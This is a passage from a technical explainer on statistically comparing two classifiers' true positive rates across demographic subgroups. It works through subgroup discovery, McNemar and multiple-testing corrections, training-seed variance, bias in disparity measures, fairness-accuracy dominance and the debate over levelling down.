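To search for differences in true positive rates instead, the analyst keeps only the people who truly belong to the class and otherwise follows the same steps. In the three-profession example this means lining up the labels that A and B give to each surgeon. The counts might look like this:

| Surgeons | Both find | Only A finds | Only B finds | Neither finds |
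|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (100) | 52 | 8 | 18 | 22 |
| Men (400) | 290 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

p₀₁ − p₁₀ is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 for women and zero for men, so Δ is +0.10. This matches the change in the surgeon gap from −0.20 under A to −0.10 under B.

The table also shows that B finds 18 women whom A misses and misses eight whom A finds, for a net gain of ten. Among men the rates are equal, but the choice of classifier still changes the result for 60 men. Separate confusion matrices for A and B wouldn't reveal this. They would look the same whether the classifiers missed the same 80 men or two entirely different sets of 80, in which case the choice would affect 160 men. Studying disagreement therefore requires both classifiers' predictions for each person.

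Δ can be similar in subgroups where the gap changed for very different reasons. In the three-profession example, it is +0.10 for surgeons, +0.12 for nurses and +0.10 for teachers. These values are so close that a tree might never split on profession, even with it among the candidate variables. Yet the gap changed for surgeons because B finds more of the women, and for nurses because it finds fewer of the men. Δ also hides the reason in the loan example, where adding race and marital status considerably narrowed the gender gap among unmarried people with at least a bachelor's degree, but largely because far fewer men got approval.

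A second search can find what the first one misses by looking for variation in p₀₁ − p₁₀ itself, without subtracting one group's value from the other's. That would separate the surgeons, where B gains, from the nurses and teachers, where it loses. For biographies, the candidate variables could also include text length, country and whether the text mentions a degree.

### Recent searches in medicine

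Much of the recent work on subgroup differences concerns clinical models, where a missed positive can be a patient who dies. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. The study used 50,650 admissions and 158 subgroups chosen in advance, and compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

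In nine subgroups, the AUCs differed by clearly more than 0.05, the minimum set beforehand. Eight of the nine consisted of heart patients, such as men with a cardiac diagnosis or heart patients over 80. Only one of the nine, the group of all 3,386 heart patients, had enough data for a reliable test. In the tenth of heart patients it ranked at highest risk, the random forest predicted 45% mortality and 54% died. The regression predicted 25% in its own highest-risk tenth, and 40% died. The two models' overall AUCs were 0.80 and 0.75, so this is better evidence that differences cluster in particular subgroups than that equally good models differ in subgroups. The choice of models also matters. When Adu Bonsu compared five models in pairs, 67 of the 158 subgroups had at least one pair that differed by more than the minimum.

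A list of subgroups written in advance can still leave out the one that matters. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) presents DiffSub, a program that searches for a rule describing where two populations, or two models' errors, differ most. It favours rules that cover many people and show a large difference, and penalises those where other characteristics still explain the outcome. The paper used it on census data to compare logistic regression with gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees. Among people without a PhD who had capital gains between $2,609 and $95,725, logistic regression was wrong about 20% of the time and gradient boosting about 3%. Two-thirds of this subgroup had high incomes, compared with a quarter of everyone. Logistic regression may therefore have been missing high earners, but an error rate counts both misses and false alarms,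 so the analyst would have to calculate the TPRs to check.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, adapted tree searches to work directly with true positive rates. Suppose a model predicts deaths after a heart attack and the candidate variable is age. Their test compares the ages of all the patients who died with the ages of those whose deaths the model predicted. If the model catches the same share of deaths at every age, the two distributions should match. They applied the method to six models with similar AUCs, from about 0.78 to 0.82, using a trial with 30,510 patients. The patients had received one of two drugs, so Neher and Wolfson first estimated what each patient's outcome would have been on the same drug. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly defined the subgroups where a model's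 TPR differed from its average. But each tree describes one model, and two models' trees may divide patients differently, so Chouldechova and G'Sell's method is the more direct way to compare a pair.

Sometimes the variable that matters isn't in the data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 223,228 chest X-rays to study a model that detects enlarged hearts. They grouped the images by visual similarity and by the model's own predictions, without using patient records. The TPR ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 resulting groups, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded facts such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

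Part of that wider range comes from the method. The group with a TPR of 98% consisted mainly of images the model had labelled positive, including almost every healthy heart in the group. Grouping images by the model's predictions is bound to produce some groups like this. Someone comparing two classifiers could avoid the problem by grouping on the images or biographies alone and then calculating both classifiers' rates in each group. It can also be hard to work out what the images in a group have in common. One group with a TPR of 10% contained many men with a high body mass index, but Bissoto and colleagues couldn't explain several others from the records they had.

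### Checking a discovered subgroup on fresh data

A search through many subgroups will turn up some large differences by chance. In a university experiment, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of the two models' scores to show admissions officers for each application. Showing the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by only 0.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They then divided the applicants by which model had given the higher score and by how far apart the scores were. Where the second model's score was four points higher, showing it appeared to raise the probability of admission by 3.7 percentage points. Where it was five points higher, showing it appeared to lower the probability by 4.7 percentage points. Both results were statistically significant, and either could have seemed convincing if reported alone, but it's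 hard to think of a reason why officers would respond in opposite ways to such similar gaps.

A search tends to exaggerate even real differences, because a subgroup is more likely to stand out when chance has enlarged its difference. Chouldechova and G'Sell used the same 6,150 defendants to find their seven subgroups and to measure them. The gap for young men may well be real, but −0.178 is probably too large an estimate of how much it would change among new defendants.

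The remedy is to search for subgroups in one set of data and measure the differences in another. Neher and Wolfson used 20% of their patients to train the models, 60% to search for subgroups and the last 20% to check them. Many of the patterns reappeared in the final set, particularly after they dropped subgroups with fewer than 50 patients. In simulations where no subgroup differed, their method still found a differing subgroup about 5% of the time, as intended, but they tested this only for the accuracy of predicted risks, not for TPRs. They describe the sizes of the differences they found in patients as exploratory, and Xu and Vreeken regard discovered subgroups as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

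A ranking of subgroups in one part of the data may not match the ranking in another. Adu Bonsu ranked the 158 subgroups in one part by an index that combined the difference between the models with the death rate. That ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with a ranking by the difference alone in another part. The two rankings measured slightly different things, but an analyst who had picked the top few subgroups from the first would have had little reason to trust the choice.

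In a comparison like the three-profession example, the analyst would randomly split the biographies in half before looking at any results. After searching the first half, they would write down the exact rule for each subgroup and the difference they expect, then calculate the rates in the second half once. If they adjust a rule after seeing the result, the second half becomes part of the search and they need new data. Splitting the data would also leave only 50 of the 100 female surgeons for the check, so one woman's result would change the TPR by two percentage points, and by more in any subgroup of those 50.

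Checking the pattern on a random half of the same dataset also can't show whether it holds elsewhere. Adu Bonsu's index ranged from 0.03 to 0.39 across 145 hospitals, and the paper recommends repeating the audit at every hospital that plans to use the model.

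## Telling real differences from sampling noise

A TPR measured on a test set is an estimate of the rate the classifier would have among everyone it might label. A second test set of the same size would contain different people and give a somewhat different rate. This sampling noise hardly matters in a cell with thousands of people, but some cells contain very few.

In Han and colleagues' comparison of two checkpoints, the labelled training data includes 221 rappers, of whom 1%, or about two people, are women from poorer countries. The researchers used 65% of the biographies for training and 25% for testing, which implies that the test data has about 85 rappers, including roughly one woman from a poorer country. With one person in the subgroup, the TPR can only be 0% or 100%. The same calculation gives about two DJs, 19 surgeons and nearly 600 professors who are women from poorer countries.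 A chart of the rates makes them all look equally reliable.

### Putting an interval around one rate

The standard error measures roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the true rate. For a TPR p̂ measured on n people, it is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

In the three-profession example, A finds 60 of the 100 female surgeons, so the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. For the men (320 of 400), it is 2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate and should contain the true rate in about 95% of test sets.

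Only people who truly belong to the class count towards the TPR's sample size, n, so a large subgroup can still have an imprecise TPR. In Bissoto and colleagues' study of enlarged hearts, 908 test X-rays showed a lung lesion, but the TPR among them was 44%, give or take 11 points, because most of those patients didn't have an enlarged heart.

The simple interval breaks down in small cells. If a classifier finds the only person in a cell, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as though one person had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives the two ends, where z is 1.96:

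(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| People found | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% | 76% to 84% |

With 100 people the choice of formula hardly matters. With ten, the simple interval includes rates above 100%, which are impossible.

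### Testing two classifiers on the same people

Among the 100 male nurses, A correctly identifies 90 and B identifies 78. The Wilson intervals are 83% to 94% for A and 69% to 85% for B. Their overlap doesn't show that the difference could easily be chance, because the intervals don't account for both classifiers having labelled the same men.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains the advantage of a shared test with an analogy. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. The same ten-point difference is stronger evidence if both sat the same exam. For the female surgeons, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 5 points with both classifiers labelling the same 100 women, but would be 6.7 points if each had labelled a separate group of 100.

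McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. The analyst discards every case that both models get right or both get wrong, since these can't favour either model. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got a remaining case right.

Among the female surgeons, that leaves 18 whom only B finds and eight whom only A finds. The probability of 18 or more heads in 26 fair tosses is 3.8%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in A's favour gives a p-value of 0.076. So if the two classifiers were equally good at finding female surgeons, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

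Suppose that among the male nurses, B finds three whom A misses, and A finds 15 whom B misses. If the two classifiers had equal true positive rates for this group, each of these 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favor A or B. The probability that three or fewer would favor B is then 0.38%, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.0075. An unpaired test on the same rates would give about 0.02.

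Software often replaces the exact calculation with an approximation once there are enough disagreements, but conventions differ on how many are enough. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test below 25 disagreements, while the evaluation tool *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses it only below 10. The choice of method can change whether a difference counts as significant. For the female surgeons, the peer-review paper's approximation, which includes a "continuity correction", gives 0.078. Without the correction, it gives 0.0499, which would count as significant. A computer can do the exact calculation instantly, so there's little reason to approximate.

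McNemar's test also assumes that the cases are independent. If a test set scraped from the web contains five near-identical biographies of one surgeon, the test treats them as five independent cases.

### Allowing for the number of cells

The three-profession example has six cells, each tested separately. If A and B were equally good in every cell and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 26%. The table below adds invented disagreements for the remaining cells.

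| Cell | People | Only B finds | Only A finds | Change in TPR from A to B (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, women | 100 | 18 | 8 | +10 | 0.076 |
| Surgeons, men | 400 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Nurses, women | 400 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Nurses, men | 100 | 3 | 15 | −12 | 0.0075 |
| Teachers, women | 250 | 20 | 15 | +2 | 0.50 |
| Teachers, men | 250 | 17 | 37 | −8 | 0.0091 |

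The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For six cells that gives 0.0083, and only the p-value for male nurses is below it.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and can find more differences. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The difference for male nurses is still significant. The difference for male teachers, with a p-value of 0.0091, is now significant too because its threshold is 0.01. The p-value for female surgeons is next, and it is above its threshold of 0.0125.

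Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared four pairs of models on the same 546 cases. In one pair, a Gemini model did better than a Grok model on 17 cases and worse on six, for a p-value of 0.035. Holm's method raised it to 0.104, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

For a table the size of Han and colleagues', with 112 cells, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00045. Even if every disagreement in a cell favours the same classifier, it takes at least 13 disagreements to get below that threshold, compared with six for 0.05 and eight for the six-cell threshold. No result from the one rapper or the two DJs could reach significance at the 112-cell threshold. An analyst who cares mainly about a few professions can therefore make differences much easier to detect by choosing those professions before seeing the results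 and testing only them.

Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding. It misses fewer real differences, so it suits a first look at a large table when the analyst plans to check the findings again.

### When only one side of a crossing holds up

The raw rates of A and B cross, with each classifier ahead in two cells. After Holm's correction, both of A's leads remain statistically significant, but neither of B's does. The data is therefore compatible with a real crossing, but also with A being at least as good as B in every cell. Showing that two classifiers cross requires evidence that A is better for one subgroup and separate evidence that B is better for another.

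B's lead among female surgeons may still be real. The estimated gain is 10 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 20, so a large improvement is about as plausible as none. Someone who chose A because they took the p-value of 0.076 as proof of no difference might give up a real benefit for women.

Testing more female surgeons would be better. If the classifiers disagreed in the same proportions on 200 women, 36 to 16, the p-value would be 0.0078, just below the six-cell threshold. If more people aren't available, the analyst can report the crossing as possible and give the interval.

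### Training the same model again

McNemar's test compares A and B as already trained, which suits an employer choosing between two finished programs. But a researcher who claims that B's training method is better for female surgeons is also making a claim about models that nobody has trained yet. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers control these choices with a number called a seed, and a different seed produces a different model.

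Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested which of these choices matters most. They trained small neural networks to predict high income from census data, with 50 runs for each setting. When they fixed the order of the examples and varied only the starting weights, the difference in TPR between women and men rose and fell almost in step across runs, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they instead fixed the weights and varied the order, the correlation was 0.05. Within a single run, the gap could change a lot from one epoch to the next while overall performance stayed fairly stable.

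The instability was greatest for groups with few training examples. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and women's TPR is calculated only from them. The share of them whose predicted label changed during training was almost twice that of any other group.

Han and colleagues' two models are the fifth and ninth epochs of one run, so another epoch might reverse some of the differences between them. The comparison with Ganesh and colleagues' results isn't exact, because Ganesh and colleagues measured the variation from epoch 100 onwards, when accuracy had settled, and Han's models may still have been improving. Ganesh and colleagues also found that the gaps at different epochs of one run varied about as much as the gaps at the end of many separate runs. A researcher who can't do 50 runs can therefore roughly estimate the noise from the later checkpoints of one.

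In speech recognition, variation between training runs can be larger than the sampling noise that researchers usually report. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech model with six different seeds and measured the share of words it got wrong. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six results spanned 4.68 percentage points, while the 95% interval from a single run was 1.76 points wide. On recordings similar to the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 points of each other, so an ordinary accuracy check wouldn't have revealed these differences.

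Adding test data doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval for their measure of disparity became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds barely changed. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours reduced the seed's effect for most groups but didn't eliminate it.

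Ginjala and colleagues also estimated how many runs a researcher would need to detect a given difference between two systems. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates across ethnic groups would take about five runs per system. Across accents, it would take 94, which they call "more than anyone will train". They calculated the variation from only six runs and consider the estimates accurate only to an order of magnitude.

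Language models add another source of noise because they can give different answers to the same question. Wang calls this prediction noise and finds that, in paired comparisons, it is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4. Someone using a language model to classify biographies could likewise request several labels for each one and use the share that are correct. This reduces only the noise in the answers, so the result for a cell with one rapper would still depend on a single person.

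### Why measures of disparity come out too high

Noise makes a single TPR too high about as often as too low, but it usually increases the measured differences between groups. Suppose a classifier finds exactly 80% of the positives in each of 100 groups, and the test set includes 50 positives per group. The measured rates will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 5.7 points, and the highest and lowest will typically be more than 25 points apart even though the true rates are equal.

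Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects all six measures of spread they examined, including the range, the average distance from the mean and the variance. For the variance they could calculate the size of the error. If the K groups have true rates μ₁ to μ_K, measured rates Y₁ to Y_K and standard errors σ₁ to σ_K, then on average

variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

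The last term is the average squared standard error, which can't be negative. It grows as groups shrink, so if the same people are split evenly into groups, an attribute with 40 categories, such as language, tends to look more unequal than one with 15, such as age, even if the true differences are the same.

The formula also provides the correction, which is to estimate the last term and subtract it:

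corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons. The variance of these two rates is 0.02. With 100 women and 400 men, as in the three-profession example, the average squared standard error is 0.0014, so the correction makes little difference. With ten women and ten men, the average is (0.024 + 0.016)/2, or 0.02, and the corrected variance is zero because a 20-point gap is no larger than chance would typically produce in a test that small.

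The correction works poorly in the smallest cells. When a group has only one member, Y is 0 or 1, so Y(1 − Y) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing for the noisiest rate in the table. The same happens in any small cell where the classifier detects all members or none.

Calculating an interval for the variance is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws people at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as before. The analyst recalculates the variance, repeats the process many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. But drawing people at random from a random sample adds a second round of noise, so one correction isn't enough. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" version subtracts the noise from both rounds, which for a group of n people with a resampled rate Y* is

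2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²

They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true variance over 1,000 simulations.

| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
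| From 10% to 90% | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When there was no disparity, the uncorrected interval was wrong every time.

Lum and colleagues then applied both versions to a model that uses US census data to predict who earns over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals suggested that its TPR clearly varied by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only the high earners among them counted towards the TPR. The test couldn't rule out that the model worked equally well for everyone, but this doesn't prove that it did.

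If two classifiers have similar rates on the same people, the upward bias is similar for both and partly cancels out in a comparison. It doesn't cancel when their rates differ a lot, because noise is greatest near 50%. In groups of 50, a classifier that finds half of the people has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for one that finds 95%. The weaker classifier will therefore look more unequal even if neither has any true disparity.

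### Methods for small groups and what they assume

The easiest way to deal with small groups is to leave them out. Sutariya and Petersen's (2025) toolbox, *meval*, lets the user set a minimum group size. It then calculates Wilson intervals for the remaining groups' TPRs, tests for differences by repeatedly shuffling people between groups, and applies Holm's correction. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised, so an analyst who excludes groups should at least list them. The toolbox compares groups under one model. Sutariya and Petersen point out that comparing two models on the same test set requires paired methods.

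*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps small groups but tests them differently. For equal opportunity, the analyst counts the people found and missed in the subgroup and in everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts from an assumption about the rates, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The default prior treats every TPR from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If a subgroup has only one member and the classifier finds that person, the updated estimate is 67%, with an interval from 16% to 99%. This estimate is more sensible than 100%, but it comes mostly from the prior.

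Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a common rule that reports unfairness whenever two groups' rates of favourable predictions differ by more than 10 percentage points. For one small subgroup in the COMPAS data, the rule reported unfairness in roughly half of 20 random splits, while the new method detected no violation in any of them. However, consistency is easier when the intervals are wide, and the method can't detect anything in very small groups. If a classifier turns down 90% of people overall, the test can't show that a subgroup is worse off unless it has at least 35 members, even if all of them are turned down.

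Large-sample formulas can also produce false positives in small groups. Adu Bonsu simulated subgroups of 25 patients for whom two models worked equally well, and the large-sample procedure reported a difference in 60.6% of them. It was much more reliable in subgroups of about 200 or more. In the study's real data, three-quarters of the subgroups defined by one attribute had enough patients for an adequate test, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three.

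Partial pooling keeps every group but combines its rate with information from the others. *MESD* (2026) uses a simple version for a different measure, the stability of a model's explanations. Applied to TPRs, it would be

pooled rate = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (rate for the whole profession), where w = n/(n + λ)

The constant λ sets how strongly small subgroups' rates move towards the overall rate. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of all rappers and λ is 20. A subgroup of one rapper with a measured TPR of 100% gets a pooled rate of 71%. A subgroup of 60 with a measured TPR of 50% gets a pooled rate of 55%.

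The analyst can choose λ or estimate it from the data. If the overall rate is p and the true variance between groups is τ², the natural value of λ is p(1 − p)/τ². For p = 0.7, choosing a λ of about 20 means assuming that the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Lum and colleagues' corrected variance is one way to estimate τ², but the estimate will be very noisy with only two or four groups.

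Partial pooling assumes that the groups resemble one another unless the data show that they differ. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a real problem in a small group. If a classifier truly finds only 30% of rappers who are women from poorer countries, and the test includes five of them, a λ of 20 will put their pooled rate at around 62%. Pooling also pulls each subgroup's difference between two classifiers towards the average for the profession, so a crossing that depends on a small subgroup may disappear. An analyst who uses pooled rates should therefore publish the raw counts alongside them.

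## Testing for dominance and looking for a third classifier that beats both

Neither A nor B dominates the other in the three-profession example, because each has the higher true positive rate in two cells. Within a single profession the comparison is often clearer, and the analyst can take the gap into account at the same time. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, define a relation called fairness-accuracy dominance for two groups, Red and Blue. Let e_r and e_b be the groups' error rates under one algorithm, and e′_r and e′_b their error rates under another. The first algorithm dominates the second if

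e_r ≤ e′_r, e_b ≤ e′_b and |e_r − e_b| ≤ |e′_r − e′_b|

with at least one of the three strictly smaller. Neither group has more errors, and the difference between them is no larger. For true positive rates the error is the miss rate, 1 − TPR, so the gap has the same size either way.

| Profession | A: women, men | B: women, men | Size of gap: A, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.10 | B dominates A |
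| Nurse | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.78 | 0, 0.12 | A dominates B |
| Teacher | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.72 | 0, 0.10 | Neither |

These results describe the measured rates, and B's lead among female surgeons may still be chance.

Ordinary dominance would give the same three results. The two relations differ when one classifier has higher rates for both groups but a wider gap. In the earlier surgeon example, classifier Q dominates S under ordinary dominance but not under the stricter relation, because Q has a five-point gap and S has none. The stricter relation therefore rules out fewer classifiers, and some of those it keeps are worse for both groups than another candidate.

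Liang and colleagues chose this dominance criterion because people with very different priorities can accept it, whether they want to minimise total errors, the worse-off group's errors or the gap between the groups' errors. They define the fairness-accuracy frontier as the set of achievable error pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. Every point on the frontier is best under some such priorities, so anyone who wants to narrow the options further has to state their priorities.

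A frontier based only on misses would be useless, because nothing could beat a program that labelled everyone a surgeon. The analyst has to count false positives as errors too, cap the number of people who get the label, or require minimum rates in the other professions.

### When narrowing the gap means more errors for both groups

Sometimes a developer can narrow the gap in error rates between two groups only by making the classifier worse for both. Liang and colleagues show that this depends on the information the algorithm has. They compare the algorithm that is best for Red with the one that is best for Blue, both using the same inputs. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error rate under its own best algorithm, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error rate under both.

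Inputs tend to be balanced when they mean different things for different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might indicate a good borrower among people with high incomes, who move for better jobs, but a bad one among people with low incomes, who move because of evictions. Skewed inputs are more informative about one group. Past healthcare costs predict the needs of White patients better than those of Black patients.

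In one of the paper's examples of skewed inputs, half the people in each group belong to the positive class, and the algorithm sees a single yes-or-no clue that is right for 75% of Red people and 67% of Blue people. Following the clue gives both groups their lowest error rates, 25% for Red and 33% for Blue. The rates are equal only if the algorithm ignores the clue, and then both are 50%. Following the clue for half the people and guessing for the rest gives 37.5% and 41.7%, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off than following it for everyone.

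With balanced inputs, nobody with priorities of the kind described above could justify such a change. Moving along the frontier from Red's best algorithm to Blue's helps Blue and hurts Red at every step. Red starts with a lower error rate than Blue and ends with a higher one, so the rates are equal at some point in between. Someone who wants a smaller gap can therefore always get it without hurting both groups. With skewed inputs, some algorithms on the frontier narrow the gap only by raising both error rates, and someone who cared enough about the gap could consistently choose one of them. The theorem establishes only that this choice is consistent, not that anyone should care that much. Collecting better data on the group with less informative inputs could remove the dilemma.

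When the inputs reveal a person's group, as pronouns usually do, the developer can set each group's error rate separately. Everywhere on the frontier, the worse-off group then has the lowest error rate the inputs allow, so narrowing the gap means raising only the better-off group's error rate.

This applies to the paralegals in Han and colleagues' comparison, where Model 2 had smaller gaps than Model 1 but lower true positive rates in all four subgroups. If the biographies reveal gender, someone who wanted Model 2's smaller gender gap could get it by keeping Model 1's rate for the gender it serves worse and lowering only the other gender's rate. Both women and men would still have higher rates than under Model 2. Whether anyone should lower a rate just to narrow a gap is disputed.

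### The dispute over levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness methods often level down and that developers can rarely justify it. Its main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower TPR for Black patients than for White patients. The developers first relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. They continue until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by relabelling some White patients as low risk, which leaves more White patients' cancers undetected and benefits no Black patient.

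Developers can level down without intending to. They usually look for the most accurate classifier that treats the groups equally, and the way to equalize the groups with the least loss of accuracy is to change the labels the model is least sure of, in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and each narrowed the gap between two groups' rates by raising one and lowering the other. They accept that this doesn't prove levelling down, since the second group's loss might have been necessary for the first group's gain. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the average TPR of every group.

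Their central objection is that levelling down harms some people and directly benefits nobody. It can also insult the group that equality was supposed to help. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The closures gave Black residents formal equality but no public pool.

Most egalitarians can reply that they value welfare as well as equality, so they can hold that Model 2 is better than Model 1 in having smaller gaps but worse overall. The philosophers Christiano and Braynen go further and argue that a proper principle of equality itself favours outcomes in which everyone is better off. Both replies answer the objection, but neither gives much reason to choose Model 2. However, Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose payments that were more equal but lower for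 everyone.

Scarcity gives egalitarians a better argument. Suppose there are 100 female and 100 male paralegals, and an employer interviews 20 people chosen at random from those the classifier finds. These invented figures compare two classifiers:

| | TPR: women, men | People found | Expected interviews: women, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 60%, 80% | 140 | 8.6, 11.4 |
| Second classifier | 55%, 55% | 110 | 10, 10 |

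The second classifier has a lower TPR for both groups, but women get more interviews because they face less competition from men. Women are better off, although a table of TPRs would make this look like levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that reducing one group's advantage can be fair when the good is scarce, as with funding for college sports, but they point out that classifiers usually aren't given information about how much there is to share. An employer, however, knows how many people it will interview. In cancer screening this argument fails unless treatment is scarce, because missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another.

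People can also level down as a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers could withhold an accurate model to pressure a company to improve it for everyone. Such a protest requires a plan, which nobody has when they pick between two checkpoints of the same model.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum, such as a TPR of at least 75% for every group. Lowering a group's rate then doesn't help a developer meet the requirement. In a demonstration on census data, they raised women's rate of positive decisions to match men's and left the men's unchanged. This typically reduces accuracy more than equalising the rates in the usual way. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that somebody still has to decide which quantity must reach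 the minimum.

### Using a different classifier for each group

An analyst comparing A and B doesn't have to pick one of them for everybody. Using B for women and A for men gives these rates:

| Profession | Women (B) | Men (A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Nurse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.82 | 0.80 | +0.02 |

The combination matches or beats both classifiers in all six cells, so there was no need to trade women's rates against men's. But it doesn't have fairness-accuracy dominance over A for teachers, because A has no gap there and the combination has a two-point gap. Someone who insists on the stricter relation would object to finding five more female teachers even though no man is worse off. The combination also has B's false positives among women, including 25 wrong surgeon labels compared with A's 15.

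More seriously, the employer would have to know each person's gender and use it in the decision. US lawyers use the term disparate treatment for deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) notes that developers often leave such characteristics out of their algorithms to avoid this. An employer that openly ran different software for women and men could be breaking the law even if it found more of the qualified people in both groups. The separate adjustments for each group in Mittelstadt and colleagues' demonstration carry the same risk.

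Leaving gender out can also have a downside. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while a company chooses the most accurate algorithm. Banning group identity as an input makes the result worse under all the priorities they consider if and only if the remaining inputs are group-balanced.

B dominates for surgeons and A for nurses, but the analyst can't choose a classifier by occupation because occupation is what the classifiers predict. The analyst can instead combine the two predictions, for instance by labelling someone a surgeon if either A or B does and otherwise using A's label. Based on the earlier counts of which surgeons each classifier finds, this rule would find 78 of the 100 female surgeons and 350 of the 400 male surgeons (87.5%). It would therefore beat both classifiers for surgeons without using gender.

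The rule would lower the TPRs for nurses and teachers. In the worst case, B labels as surgeons all 37 male teachers whom only A classifies correctly, and the TPR for male teachers falls from 80% to 65%. The rule is effectively a third classifier, so the analyst would need a full table of rates for it.

### Testing whether a better alternative exists

An analyst who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that looks better by luck. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a test that allows for this. It starts from the assumption that no permitted algorithm improves on the current one for both groups while also narrowing the gap, and it works as follows:

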